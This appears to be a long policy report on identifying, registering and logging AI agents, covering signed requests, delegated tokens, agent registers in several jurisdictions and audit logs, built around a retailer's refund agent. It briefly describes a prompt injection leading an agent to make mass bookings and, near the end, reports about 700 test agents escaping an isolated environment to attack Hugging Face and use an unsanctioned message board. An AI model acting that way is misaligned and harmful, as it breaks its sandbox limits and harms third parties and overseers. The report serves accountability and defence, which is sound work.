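3. **Verification.** The server uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks that the signature hasn't expired and that the digest matches the form.
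4. **Decision.** The server applies the courier firm's own rules, for example to accept up to 50 signed bookings an hour from this provider.

A server that checks a signature may find it valid or invalid, or may be unable to tell, perhaps because the company's key list is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat an undecided case as one signal among others, not as a pass or a fail. A small courier firm doesn't need to write verification software if the service in front of its website does the checking.

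The draft doesn't require the signature to cover the form's contents, because most automated requests only fetch a page. A provider can therefore comply with the draft and still protect its bookings poorly. If the signature covers only the courier firm's domain, anyone who obtains a copy of the request can attach that signature to any other request to the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours, which is long enough to order many vans in the small company's name. If the signature covers the page and the form and expires after a minute, a thief can only repeat the same pick-up order within that minute. The courier firm can prevent even that by requiring a one-time number in each signature.

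### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that list signed the covered parts of the request. The encrypted connection shows which domain supplied the list, so the courier firm can link the booking to that domain. The firm does not learn who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether the retailer wanted the booking. A fraudster can register a domain, publish keys and sign every request correctly.

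The signature also does not show that the agent worked as intended. If a prompt injection made the refund agent book a hundred vans, every booking would have a valid signature, because the company's software signs whatever the agent sends. The courier firm could still use the signatures to find out within minutes whom to call.

A site that checks signatures carelessly can blame the wrong company. Suppose an attacker publishes a key on his own domain, and the courier firm's server stores it after an ordinary visit. He then signs a booking with that key but names the small company's domain. If the server searches its stored keys by fingerprint alone, it will find the key, accept the signature and attribute the booking to the small company. The company can't notice, because nobody consults its real key list. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up each key together with the location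 it came from.

Theft of the private key is worse because the thief can sign new requests. The draft provides no way to revoke a key, so the company can only delete it from the list. Each website keeps accepting the key until its stored copy of the list expires, which takes up to 24 hours in the draft's sample list. A provider whose agent makes bookings could set the period to one hour, though websites would then have to look up the list more often. The provider should also use a separate key for each product, so that one theft doesn't compromise them all.

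### Stating whose authority the agent carries

A signature identifies the sender, but the courier firm may also need to know whether the agent is allowed to use the retailer's business account. The retailer could give the agent its password, but then the agent could do anything an employee can, and the courier firm couldn't tell the agent from an employee.

With a delegated credential, the retailer grants only part of its authority. OAuth, the standard that lets people connect one online service to another without sharing a password, already works this way. The retailer logs in at the courier firm and approves the agent. The courier firm then issues a token, a piece of data that the agent presents with each booking. The token might allow this agent to book return pick-ups for this retailer, up to 100 a day, until the end of the month. The retailer can cancel the token without changing its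 password.

This is the strongest of these methods because it connects an action to a principal and a set of permissions. It also requires the most preparation, because the retailer needs an account and the courier firm has to issue tokens. Signatures work between strangers, so a provider will usually want both methods.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on identity and authorization for AI agents in February 2026. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to limit its permissions when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. It considers applying existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic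 identities.

The paper is a non-binding draft for discussion. Comments closed on 2 April 2026, and NIST planned to use them to decide the project's scope and whether to build a demonstration. The project is meant to produce a practical guide based on commercially available products. The guide would help the retailer control how the refund agent uses its order database. The courier firm would gain little, because the project's first stage focuses on agents inside an organisation and excludes external agents from untrusted sources.

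#### When one agent hands work to another

Delegation can make it unclear which agent is acting and for whom. Suppose the refund agent passes its courier bookings to a booking agent from another company. If the booking agent signs with the small company's key, the courier firm can't distinguish the two agents, and the other company can sign anything in the small company's name. If it signs with its own key, the courier firm can't tell from the signature that the booking is for the small company.

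The draft by Meunier and Major allows a request to carry two signatures, and the second can cover the first. The courier firm then has evidence that both companies contributed to the booking, but not that one authorised the other. Tokens can provide evidence of that authorisation. An OAuth extension from 2020 allows a token to name both the party who granted the authority and the party using it. A new token can also carry narrower permissions than the one it replaces, so the booking agent would receive permission for one pick-up on Saturday rather than 100 a day.

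At the San Francisco meeting, engineers also held an exploratory session on tracing delegation between agents. Flanagan doubts that everyone in a transaction needs to see the full chain of delegation. The courier firm has to know that someone with authority ordered the van, but it may not need the name of every company whose software helped.

### A look-up page for website owners

Few owners of small websites will inspect an agent's signature. They need a way to identify agents that requires no technical knowledge, such as a simple web page.

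Suppose the courier firm's manager arrives on Monday to find 40 bookings that nobody wants. Her booking system shows the small company's domain beside each one. She finds a page for website owners on that domain and enters the time and number of a booking and, if her system kept it, the signature. The page gives one of three answers: the agent made the booking, the signature is false and someone may be misusing the company's name, or the details are not enough to tell. If the agent made the booking, the page also shows the agent's version, a reference number and the phone number of someone who can stop the agent.

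The page should ask for details that only the recipient of a request would have, and it should never show the name of the customer or the retailer. Otherwise a competitor could use it to find out who the company's clients are. A button that stops the agent from visiting a site would also be useful, but the site's owner should first have to prove that she controls the site, for instance by placing a code on it. The company can answer questions about unsigned requests only if it has kept a record of what its agent sent.

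Another draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), proposes a standard, machine-readable description of a signing agent. If hosting companies adopted it, their control panels could show a website owner whose agent had visited the site, without her having to search for the provider's page. A list of these descriptions is a form of register.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

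The transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act protect people, not websites. Providers must disclose that an agent is AI only if the agent deals directly with people, and they need not do so if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The disclosure must be clear and come no later than the first interaction.

For the refund agent, a short statement at the top of its first reply would be enough: "This is an automated assistant. It can pay refunds and arrange collections." A notice in the retailer's privacy policy would come too late and be too hard to find. An email signed "Anna from customer care" would be worse, since nothing in it makes it obvious that a machine wrote it. The provider should build the statement into the product so that the retailer can translate it but not delete it.

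The courier firm gets much less from Article 50. When the agent fills in a web form that other software processes, it isn't dealing directly with a person, so the duty to disclose probably doesn't arise. If it writes to an employee in the firm's support chat, the employee must be told that AI is involved, but Article 50 doesn't require the agent to say who made it or for whom it acts. The separate duty to put machine-readable marks on generated text doesn't require this either.

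### Amazon, Perplexity and the cost of being recognised

An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, which gives its provider a reason to keep it anonymous. Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity concerns this problem. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends pictures of the browser window to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site.

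In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome and refusing to act openly in Amazon's store. Amazon sued in November, alleging that Perplexity had "purposely configured" the software not to identify the agent's activities (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying. It also argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, according to *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day.

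A district judge sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026 and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained. An appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, then set the order aside on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) placed Perplexity's decision not to send an identifying header "at the core of the dispute", since the header would have let Amazon block the assistant.

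The legal question was the narrower one of who had accessed Amazon, because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes whoever accesses a computer without authorisation. The court found that the user had, with the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's own servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. Smith added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability. He limited the decision to the facts before the court, left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

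The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Eleven days later, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The case is now back in the lower court, where Amazon's contract claims are the main thing to watch.

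Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can't see people's passwords. Amazon was able to block Muse even though it carried no identifier, so staying anonymous doesn't guarantee an agent access.

The August ruling gives the refund agent's provider little reason to hide the agent's identity. Perplexity's Comet runs on the user's computer, whereas the refund agent runs on the small company's servers, which contact the courier firm directly. The reasoning that helped Perplexity therefore applies much less to the refund agent.

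A site's business will largely determine whether it admits a declared agent. A courier firm earns money from every pick-up, so it has good reason to admit a well-behaved agent and limit how many bookings the agent makes. A shop that sells advertising and offers its own agents has reason to refuse. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which in her view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for a courier firm with many rivals, since a retailer can use another firm. It is harder to accept for a dominant shop, where a refusal also limits what customers can do with their own accounts.

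Lawmakers could forbid large platforms to block agents merely for identifying themselves, while still letting platforms block agents that misbehave. Providers would then have much less to lose by identifying their agents. Without such a rule, providers of shopping agents will keep weighing disclosure against the risk of losing access to platforms, even if there is a technical standard for identification.

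### Accountability without revealing the principal

Identifying agents also threatens the privacy of the people they serve. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller who asks her agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Those instructions reveal far more about her than her visits to airline websites would. If different sites could recognise the same agent, they could combine their records, much as advertisers already do with browsing histories.

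When thousands of people's assistants sign with one product key, a website's operator can tell which product is calling but little more. Giving each user a personal key lets the operator track that user. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individuals and against long-lived identifiers that are unique across the web. The choice of key matters less for the refund agent, because the retailer's name is probably already on the parcel.

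But a website harmed by an agent can't tell from a shared product key which user to hold responsible. Hadfield and colleagues describe a scheme that workshop participants designed in August 2026 to combine privacy with accountability. The user registers the agent with an independent body, which records who is responsible for it. The agent then shows websites a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. "Pairwise" usually means that each site receives a different identifier, so two sites can't match their records by comparing identifiers. If the agent causes harm, the injured party asks the registering body to trace the identifier to a person.

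Websites would choose how much to check. A news site might ignore the identifier, a shop might confirm that it exists, and a bank might ask for parts of a profile that lists the underlying model, the provider, the principal and the scope of the agent's authority. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and release it only through a legal process. Hadfield and colleagues think this could start with existing standards and without new legislation.

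The registering body is the weak point because it knows who is behind every pseudonym, which makes it attractive to thieves and to governments that want to watch people. Splitting the data between several organisations would reduce that risk but not remove it. Pseudonyms also can't hide what the task itself reveals, such as the shopper's delivery address.

Some websites only want to limit automated traffic, so they don't need an identifier for each agent. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets a site separate wanted from unwanted automated traffic, and enforce limits on it, without linking a request to a particular sender. That would suit an agent comparing prices on fifty sites, but not one booking couriers, because the courier firm couldn't find out afterwards who had booked the vans. A personal assistant could browse with the anonymous system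 and use a pseudonym for purchases.

### Agents that never identify themselves

Criminals won't sign their requests, or will sign them from a domain they abandon the next day. Meunier and Major accept this, and designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. The working group's charter excludes methods of detecting bots that don't take part.

Signatures are still useful to honest providers. If a fraudster uses the refund agent's name to make false bookings, the courier firm can see that the signature is missing or wrong and doesn't have to block the real agent. The firm can also let signed traffic through quickly, which leaves it more time to examine the rest. This benefit grows as more senders sign their requests. Most web requests currently have no signature, including nearly everything people do in their own browsers, so the firm can't infer anything about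 a sender from a missing signature.

Refusing every unsigned request could make agents identifiable sooner, but much of the burden would fall on people. Hadfield and colleagues warn of the trouble identity systems cause for humans who have to prove that they are not agents. They prefer to make the requirement depend on what is at stake, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. An agent would have to identify itself, and perhaps supply further information, before opening an account, renting AI chips or ordering the synthesis of biological materials.

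This answers much of the objection, because a criminal can ignore a voluntary standard more easily than a bank's refusal to proceed. But it works only where a gatekeeper like the bank exists and does its job. An agent that sends fraudulent emails or breaks into servers doesn't need anyone's permission, so ordinary security measures and police work have to deal with it.

Most people who run their own agents have nothing to hide. Someone who builds an agent at home from an open model can publish a key on a personal domain and sign requests just as a company does. But a domain used by one person identifies that person almost as surely as a name, so the hobbyists who take the most care to identify their agents would give up the most privacy. Pseudonyms from an independent body would therefore be more valuable to people who run their own agents than to a large provider's customers, who can hide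 among thousands of others.

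## Setting up a register of agents

A register is a list of agents or their providers that others can consult. It means that someone other than the provider holds some of the information about an agent. This matters because the small company controls both the key that signs a booking, linking it to a domain, and the look-up page on that domain that can confirm it. A dishonest company could sign every booking, publish a convincing page and never answer the phone.

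The United States and Estonia have bills that would create such registers, China has a national standard for agents' identity codes, and the EU is to list high-risk AI systems. These schemes list different things, and most would do little to help the courier firm.

### What a register adds to a signed request

Suppose the courier firm again finds 40 unwanted bookings, all with valid signatures from the small company's domain. The manager looks up the domain in a register and finds the phone number of someone who can stop the agent. The company could have put the same number on its own website, but nothing would happen if nobody answered. The operator of a register can remove companies that don't answer.

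The entry can also state what the agent may do. If it sets a limit of two bookings per return, the courier firm's software can reject a third booking for the same parcel without knowing the agent's instructions. This limit applies to the product as a whole, so the firm still needs something like the retailer's token to check whether a particular retailer has authorised a particular booking.

Finally, a register lets the operator mark an agent as suspended, so that other courier firms can refuse its bookings before they lose money themselves. Without a register, only the small company can withdraw its agent's credentials, by deleting its public key. Marking the agent as suspended has no effect on anyone who doesn't check the register. The retailer's payment interface doesn't check it, so the agent would go on paying refunds.

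### What to list

A register can list providers, products, versions or running instances. If thirty retailers use the refund agent and each task runs in its own instance, a register of instances would need 1.2 million new entries a month for this one product, and most would be useless after a minute. A register of versions would need perhaps two new entries a month, and a register of products would need one entry in total.

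Listing only providers is the simplest option, but suspending one agent would then mean suspending all of its provider's agents. If the small company also sold an agent that answers questions about opening hours, a fault in the courier bookings would remove both from the list. A sensible compromise is one entry per provider, with its products listed underneath and a field for the current version that the provider updates. The company's own records can track the instances, since every request carries a task number.

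### Who runs the register and checks the entries

A public authority can compel providers to answer and give them a formal right of appeal, but it may take months to act. An industry body can act faster, but it depends on fees from the companies it may have to suspend.

Checking a provider's identity and contact details takes little work. The register's software can ask the applicant to place a code on its domain, which proves control of the domain. Staff can compare the company number with the official company register and ring the emergency number. These checks don't show whether the agent behaves well. Assessing that takes far more work, because an assessor needs access to the agent and its test results. It would be reasonable to check every provider's identity and contact details, and to assess behaviour only for agents that can cause serious losses.

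### Keeping entries current

Entries go out of date when people change jobs. Suppose a provider's emergency contact changes once every two years on average, at random times, and the provider corrects the entry only when the register asks. If the register asks every *T* years, the share of entries that are wrong at any moment is

1 − (1 − e^(−*T*/2)) / (*T*/2)

About 21% of entries are wrong when providers are asked to confirm them yearly, compared with about 6% when they are asked quarterly. An entry should therefore lapse unless the provider confirms it every few months.

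Suspensions have to spread much faster. Websites will keep copies of the register's answers, as they do with keys. A courier firm that accepts 50 signed bookings an hour could accept up to 1,200 more after a suspension if it refreshes its copy once a day, or up to 50 if it refreshes every hour.

The provider should be able to suspend its own agent at once. When anyone else asks for a suspension, the register's operator should require evidence and offer a quick appeal, because a rival could otherwise use false complaints to disrupt returns at thirty retailers. Withdrawn entries should stay visible with their dates, so that a courier firm can still trace a booking made by an agent that its provider has since retired.

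### A sample entry

An entry for the refund agent might look like this:

| Field | Content | Who can see it | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Legal name, company number and address of the small company | Everyone | The register, against official company records |
| Product and version | Refund agent, version 4.2, in service since 16 November 2026 | Everyone | Nobody; the provider's own statement |
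| Purpose | Answers retailers' customers, pays refunds, books collections | Everyone | Nobody; the provider's own statement |
| Limits that affect outsiders | At most two courier bookings per return | Everyone | An independent tester, in 3,000 simulated bookings |
| Payment limits | €200 per refund, and a daily cap | Authorities and retailers that use the agent | The same tester |
| Signing keys | Location of the key list on the company's domain | Everyone | The register, with a code on the domain |
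| Urgent contact | Duty phone, staffed day and night | Everyone | The register, with a test call every three months |
| Status | Active; courier bookings suspended 3–4 October 2026 because of a loop with another agent | Everyone | The register |
| Last confirmed | 1 December 2026 | Everyone | The register |

The payment limits aren't public because the courier firm doesn't need them and a fraudster who knew them could keep each claim just below them. Like the look-up page, the entry leaves out the retailers' names. The last column is the most useful for judging how far to trust the entry, since two of the fields rest on the provider's word alone.

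### The AI AGENT Act

In the United States, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would make registration a condition of access to large platforms. Warner published a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), on 21 July. The Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. In a summary of the bill, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says it is pending there and expects it to change in committee.

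The bill covers agents that act for users of platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would require such a platform to maintain an interface through which a user's chosen agent can shop, post or change settings on the same terms as the user. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agent used that interface. The bill would cover a shopping assistant that buys from Amazon, but it would cover the refund agent only if that agent dealt with such a platform. It might not resolve a dispute like the one over Perplexity's Comet, because, as Davis Wright Tremaine note, it envisages a separate interface for agents and doesn't address an agent that controls the user's own browser.

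The draft lets the FTC accept registration by self-attestation, in which the provider itself declares that it complies. The FTC or an independent certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration, but the draft doesn't require the agent to wait for the result. In those 180 days, an agent as busy as the refund agent is at a single retailer would complete about 240,000 tasks. In *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), the senator's office nevertheless calls the list a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", which is too strong a description when a provider has only attested to its own compliance.

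Certifiers would publish standards and assess providers periodically. The FTC would presume that a provider with a valid certificate complies with its duties until someone shows otherwise. A certifier could not earn most of its revenue from any single provider or platform, but one with ten equally large clients in the industry would meet this rule while still depending on the industry for all its income.

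An agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or depart from the user's directions. It may not use the user's data for advertising, or hand its authority to another company's agent without specific permission. Users can't waive these protections. A shopping assistant would break these duties if it recommended a more expensive kettle because the seller paid a commission.

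These duties of loyalty are owed to the user, so they protect third parties much less. The draft requires the FTC to set up a complaints procedure for users, large platforms and agents. A courier firm with 200,000 customers does not belong to any of these groups, even if an agent has flooded it with bookings.

A provider that breaches its duties can lose its registration, and all its agents then lose access. Platforms may also shut out an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud or fails their security standards. If the agent fails the security standards, the platform must give its reasons, report the denial to the FTC and allow time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider can appeal. Registering would give small providers some protection, since platforms can now simply block them.

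The draft directs NIST to identify or develop standards that let software check an agent's identity and registration status and receive notice of revocations in real time. Without them, a platform's staff would have to look up providers by hand.

It is less clear what the register would contain. According to another law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), it would track both providers and designations, meaning which agents users have chosen. The draft's registration clause doesn't require designations to be tracked, and Congress would do well to leave them out. A national list of who uses which agent would be far more attractive to thieves than a list of companies.

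### Estonia's agent code

In the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, Prime Minister Kristen Michal proposed in June 2026 that people and companies could give an agent limited powers, such as only viewing data or making payments up to a set amount. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, describes the plan as an extension of Estonia's existing system for identity and delegated authority, and disagrees with the suggestion in some headlines that it would give machines legal rights.

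In October the government circulated a draft law with 12 days for comments, and practitioners, public agencies and lawyers criticised it, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), a report in the Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости. The original plan would have let individuals and companies register several agents. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the draft would at first let only individuals register, with one agent each. The register would link the agent's code to the person, so that authorities could check whom the agent acts for. The economy minister, Liina Vahtras, said the codes would not give agents identities of their own.

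In 11 pages of comments, Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, called the draft incomplete and contradictory and warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registration alone doesn't make an agent secure, and that the agent also needs ways to prove its identity and sign documents that are as strong as the ID card or mobile equivalents Estonians use.

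Registration could make accounts less secure. For example, a woman who logs in to her bank and the tax office with a card and a PIN might register an agent and give it authority over both accounts. If the agent needs only its code and a password to log in, a thief who steals the password can get into both accounts without her card.

Ansper's objection is convincing, because anyone can copy a code unless the agent must also prove that it holds a secret key. The objection concerns the order of work more than registers in general. The state's information system authority (RIA) already runs a project, *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, that examines how existing identity and authorisation services could support agents. It would be safest to settle that question before issuing codes.

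No ministry approved the draft by the deadline, and the State Chancellery was the only government body that did. The cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on 12 November, according to Teige's *Estonia’s Code for AI* (2026). The bill would amend the Public Information Act, so it still needs parliament's consent. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a publicity stunt, according to Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026).

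Starting with one agent per person limits the damage if something goes wrong, but it also makes the trial less informative. The retailer couldn't register the refund agent, because the retailer is a company. Someone who uses one assistant for travel and another for taxes would have to choose between them. And if a faulty update affected thousands of people's agents, a website couldn't tell which company to call from a code that only identifies a person.

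### China's standard and industry pact

China's market regulator published a national standard for connecting AI agents on 26 June 2026. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026), citing the state broadcaster, reports that the standard has seven parts, ranging from the overall architecture to identity codes and tool use. It is meant to create a single framework for managing the identities of all agents. Its purpose is partly commercial, since companies could use standard components instead of building their own.

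A shared code format would help with the booking loop between the refund agent and the courier firm's agent, because each could recognise the other and count its requests. Setting the format is easier than running the register, which requires someone to issue the codes, check the applicants and decide who may trace a code to a user. If the state did all three, it would be able to carry out the surveillance that Chan and colleagues warned about in 2024.

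In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi signed a voluntary pact on agents, led by a research institute under the industry ministry. *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight commitments, including verification and trust mechanisms for agents and shared infrastructure to connect them. The signatories also accept oversight by industry associations and the public. The commitments are general and set no deadline or measurable target, so an outsider would find it hard to hold a company to them.

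### The EU database and industry directories

The EU's AI Act uses risk categories to determine which systems must be registered. Under Articles 49 and 71, providers of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III must enter them in a European Commission database before release. Each entry includes the provider's contact details, the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and its status, such as on the market or recalled. Most of this is public, but systems for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section, and those for critical infrastructure go into national registers.

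The recruitment agent would need an entry in the database once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, and rejected applicants could use it to find the provider. The refund agent would not appear. The Act also doesn't require entries to include signing keys, so a website couldn't use the database to match a request to a system. Providers enter the data themselves, and the Act doesn't require anyone to verify an entry before it appears.

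Industry directories are much closer to what the courier firm needs. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, keeps a directory of bots and signed agents that it has verified. Operators apply to be listed, and website owners who use Cloudflare can admit or block listed agents in their settings. Visa has a similar scheme in which shops check a shopping agent's signature against the keys of agents that Visa has approved.

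These directories are fast enough for web traffic, but a private company decides who is listed. Cloudflare also sells protection against bots, so it has a commercial interest in how websites treat unlisted ones. The IETF's draft format for describing agents could reduce this dependence on a private company, because anyone could use it to publish a list and websites could choose which lists to use.

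| Scheme | What it lists | Who checks entries | Use to the courier firm | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | Providers of consumers' agents | FTC or certifiers, within 180 days | None, unless it is a very large platform | Bill |
| Estonia's agent code | One agent per person | The state | Little; the refund agent couldn't register | Bill approved by cabinet |
| China's standard | Identity codes for agents | Depends on who issues the codes | Could help its booking agent recognise others | Published |
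| EU database | High-risk systems | Nobody before publication | None; the refund agent isn't high-risk | Duty applies in practice from December 2027 |
| Cloudflare's directory | Bots and signed agents | Cloudflare | Good, if the firm is a customer | In use |

### What domain names show about accuracy

The register of internet domain names has had wrong entries for decades. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, has long required owners to supply contact details. In 2010 the research organisation NORC checked about 1,400 records for ICANN. Only 23% passed its strictest test, which required a valid address, a link between the named owner and that address, and the owner's confirmation that the details were correct.

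ICANN then tightened the rules with its 2013 standard contract, which requires firms that sell domains to verify the owner's email address or phone number. If the owner doesn't respond, the firm must check by hand or suspend the domain. In checks that ICANN ran until 2018, almost every record had at least one working email address or phone number.

The later result shows only whether a message would arrive, not whether the named owner was real, so a fraudster with a working mailbox would pass. Similar checks in an agent register would probably let the courier firm reach an honest provider, but they would catch few dishonest ones. Catching more would require verifying companies against official records, as in the sample entry.

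Privacy law later made it harder to check the accuracy of domain owners' details. In 2018 the firms that sell domains hid most of these details to comply with the GDPR, and ICANN stopped its programme of checks. A register of companies can avoid much of this problem by publishing a duty phone number instead of an employee's name, but a register of individuals, such as Estonia's, can't.

### Objections to registers

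The danger of attack depends on what a register holds. A list of providers contains little worth stealing, so an attacker would rather change an entry. If he replaced the location of the refund agent's keys with the location of his own, websites that trusted the register would accept his bookings as coming from the small company. The register's operator can guard against this by notifying the company of every change and delaying key changes by a day, except for emergency revocations.

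Officials with legitimate access can also be a threat when register entries link to people. Estonia suspended its Financial Intelligence Unit's use of another state register to access bank data after an inspection found that the unit had obtained statements without an adequate legal basis. The suspension lasted more than a year, according to Daily Baltic's *Parliament approves rules for financial intelligence unit to regain bank-data access* (2026).

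Estonia also has a partial remedy, a tracker that shows people which agencies have looked at their data. The justice minister says it has helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. It covers only 22 databases, but Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that a bill would extend it to about 300. The tracker should cover any agent register linked to people from the day the register opens.

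For small providers, the burden depends mostly on who must be assessed. Filling in the sample entry would take the small company a few hours, but a full assessment after every new version could cost more than the agent earns. The draft AI AGENT Act also counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so they would have to register with the FTC before their agent could use a large platform's interface. Self-attestation keeps registration inexpensive but provides a weaker check. A fairer rule would exempt personal agents below a certain volume and reserve full assessments for agents that many people use.

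False reassurance is harder to prevent. Website owners may treat any listed agent as safe, just as many people once took the padlock in a browser to mean that a website was honest. Showing who checked each field helps people who read the entry, but most websites will simply apply a rule such as "admit if listed". The register should therefore at least let their software check separately whether the register's operator has verified the provider's identity and whether anyone has tested the agent.

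The objection that agents are too numerous or short-lived to list is strong against registering instances but weak against registering providers and products. A register of products would still miss some agents, as the Hugging Face breach shows. Davis Wright Tremaine, citing an investigation by METR, write that about 700 agents carried out the attack and that more than 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI had been testing these agents in what was supposed to be an isolated environment, so it would have had no reason to list them in a register of released products.

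## Deciding what the log must contain

A register can give the courier firm a number to call about an unwanted booking, but the person who answers can explain the booking only if the agent's log contains the right information. A provider can work out what to record from the questions an investigator would ask:

- Who asked for what? The retailer gave the agent its general task, and a customer's email started this particular one.
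- What did the agent read? Besides the email, this includes attachments, web pages, the refund policy and notes from the agent's memory.
- Which tools did it call, and with which inputs?
- What did each tool return?
- Who or what approved the action? It may have been an employee or a rule in the payment code. If it was an employee, the log should also show what she saw, because a screen with only "€80, damaged" gives her the agent's claim and not the customer's email.
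- Which versions of the model, instructions and permissions were in force?

The software around the model should write these entries as the events occur, since the agent's own account is no substitute.

### What Article 12 requires and leaves open

For high-risk systems such as the recruitment agent, logging will be a legal duty from December 2027. Article 12 of the AI Act requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after release, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation.

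The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a list of suspects. Those logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who checked the result. The article has no such list for recruitment, so it leaves open whether the recruitment agent's log must contain the full CV, every tool call or the model's reasoning. It also doesn't prescribe a format or require a number linking the provider's records to anyone else's.

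If the agent stores notes on past hires, a log containing only a start time, an end time and the final ranking is probably not enough. Logs are supposed to help identify substantial modifications, and those three entries wouldn't show which notes had shifted the agent's rankings.

Two standards are meant to supply the missing detail. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. ISO/IEC 24970 covers only logging in AI systems, and Nannini and colleagues list it as a supporting standard for the Act rather than a main one. Both were drafts in early 2026, and prEN 18229-1 had not yet gone out for public enquiry. Once the Commission has listed a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider following it meets the requirements it covers. A draft does not create this presumption, so until then the recruitment agent's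 provider has to justify its own choice of fields.

### The log of one wrongful refund

The Act does not require the refund agent's provider to keep a log, but the provider will need one when the retailer disputes a payment. Suppose version 7 of the retailer's refund policy lets customers keep damaged goods worth less than €100 and get their money back at once. For any other return, the agent books a courier and pays only after the courier scans the parcel. The payment code releases a refund without a scan if the agent gives "damaged" as the reason and the amount is below €100.

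On 2 December 2026 a customer writes: "The kettle is green and I ordered blue. The box was crushed too. Please collect it." The agent pays her €80 immediately. When the driver comes on Friday, nobody is at home, so she has both the kettle and the money.

| Event | Time | What happened | Details in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:14:02 | Email arrived | Message number, sender, full text |
| 2 | 10:14:03 | Task started | Acting for the retailer; agent version 4.2; dated model version; instructions 31; refund policy 7; permissions 12 |
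| 3 | 10:14:09 | Agent called the order look-up | Order 88410 |
| 4 | 10:14:10 | Order database replied | Blue kettle, €80, delivered 30 November |
| 5 | 10:14:21 | Agent requested a refund | Order 88410, €80, reason "damaged" |
| 6 | 10:14:21 | Payment code allowed it | Rule for damaged goods under €100; no human approval |
| 7 | 10:14:23 | Payment interface confirmed | €80 paid, payment P-5530 |
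| 8 | 10:14:38 | Agent submitted the courier's form | Customer's address, one parcel, Friday 4 December |
| 9 | 10:14:41 | Courier's website confirmed | Booking K-912 |
| 10 | 10:14:52 | Agent sent a reply | Message number, full text |
| 11 | 10:14:53 | Task ended | Completed |

Every event also carries the number T-48151. This is the trace identifier, which the software attaches to each step of one task.

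The customer complained about the colour and mentioned damage only to the box, but the agent's refund request gave "damaged" as the reason. The order data was correct and the payment code applied its rule as written, so the mistake happened at event 5, when the model turned the email into a request. The log also shows a design weakness, because the payment code relied on the model for the fact that decided whether the customer had to return the kettle.

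Recording the request and its result as separate events also helps when a connection fails. If event 5 had no event 7 after it, the provider would know that the payment's outcome was uncertain, and could check the account before the agent tried again and risked paying twice.

#### Deleting one field at a time

A provider can test whether each field is necessary by removing it and trying to investigate the refund again.

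| Deleted field | Question that nobody can answer | Effect on this case |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the email | What did the agent read? | The customer may have lied about damage, the agent may have misread her, or the email may have contained a prompt injection |
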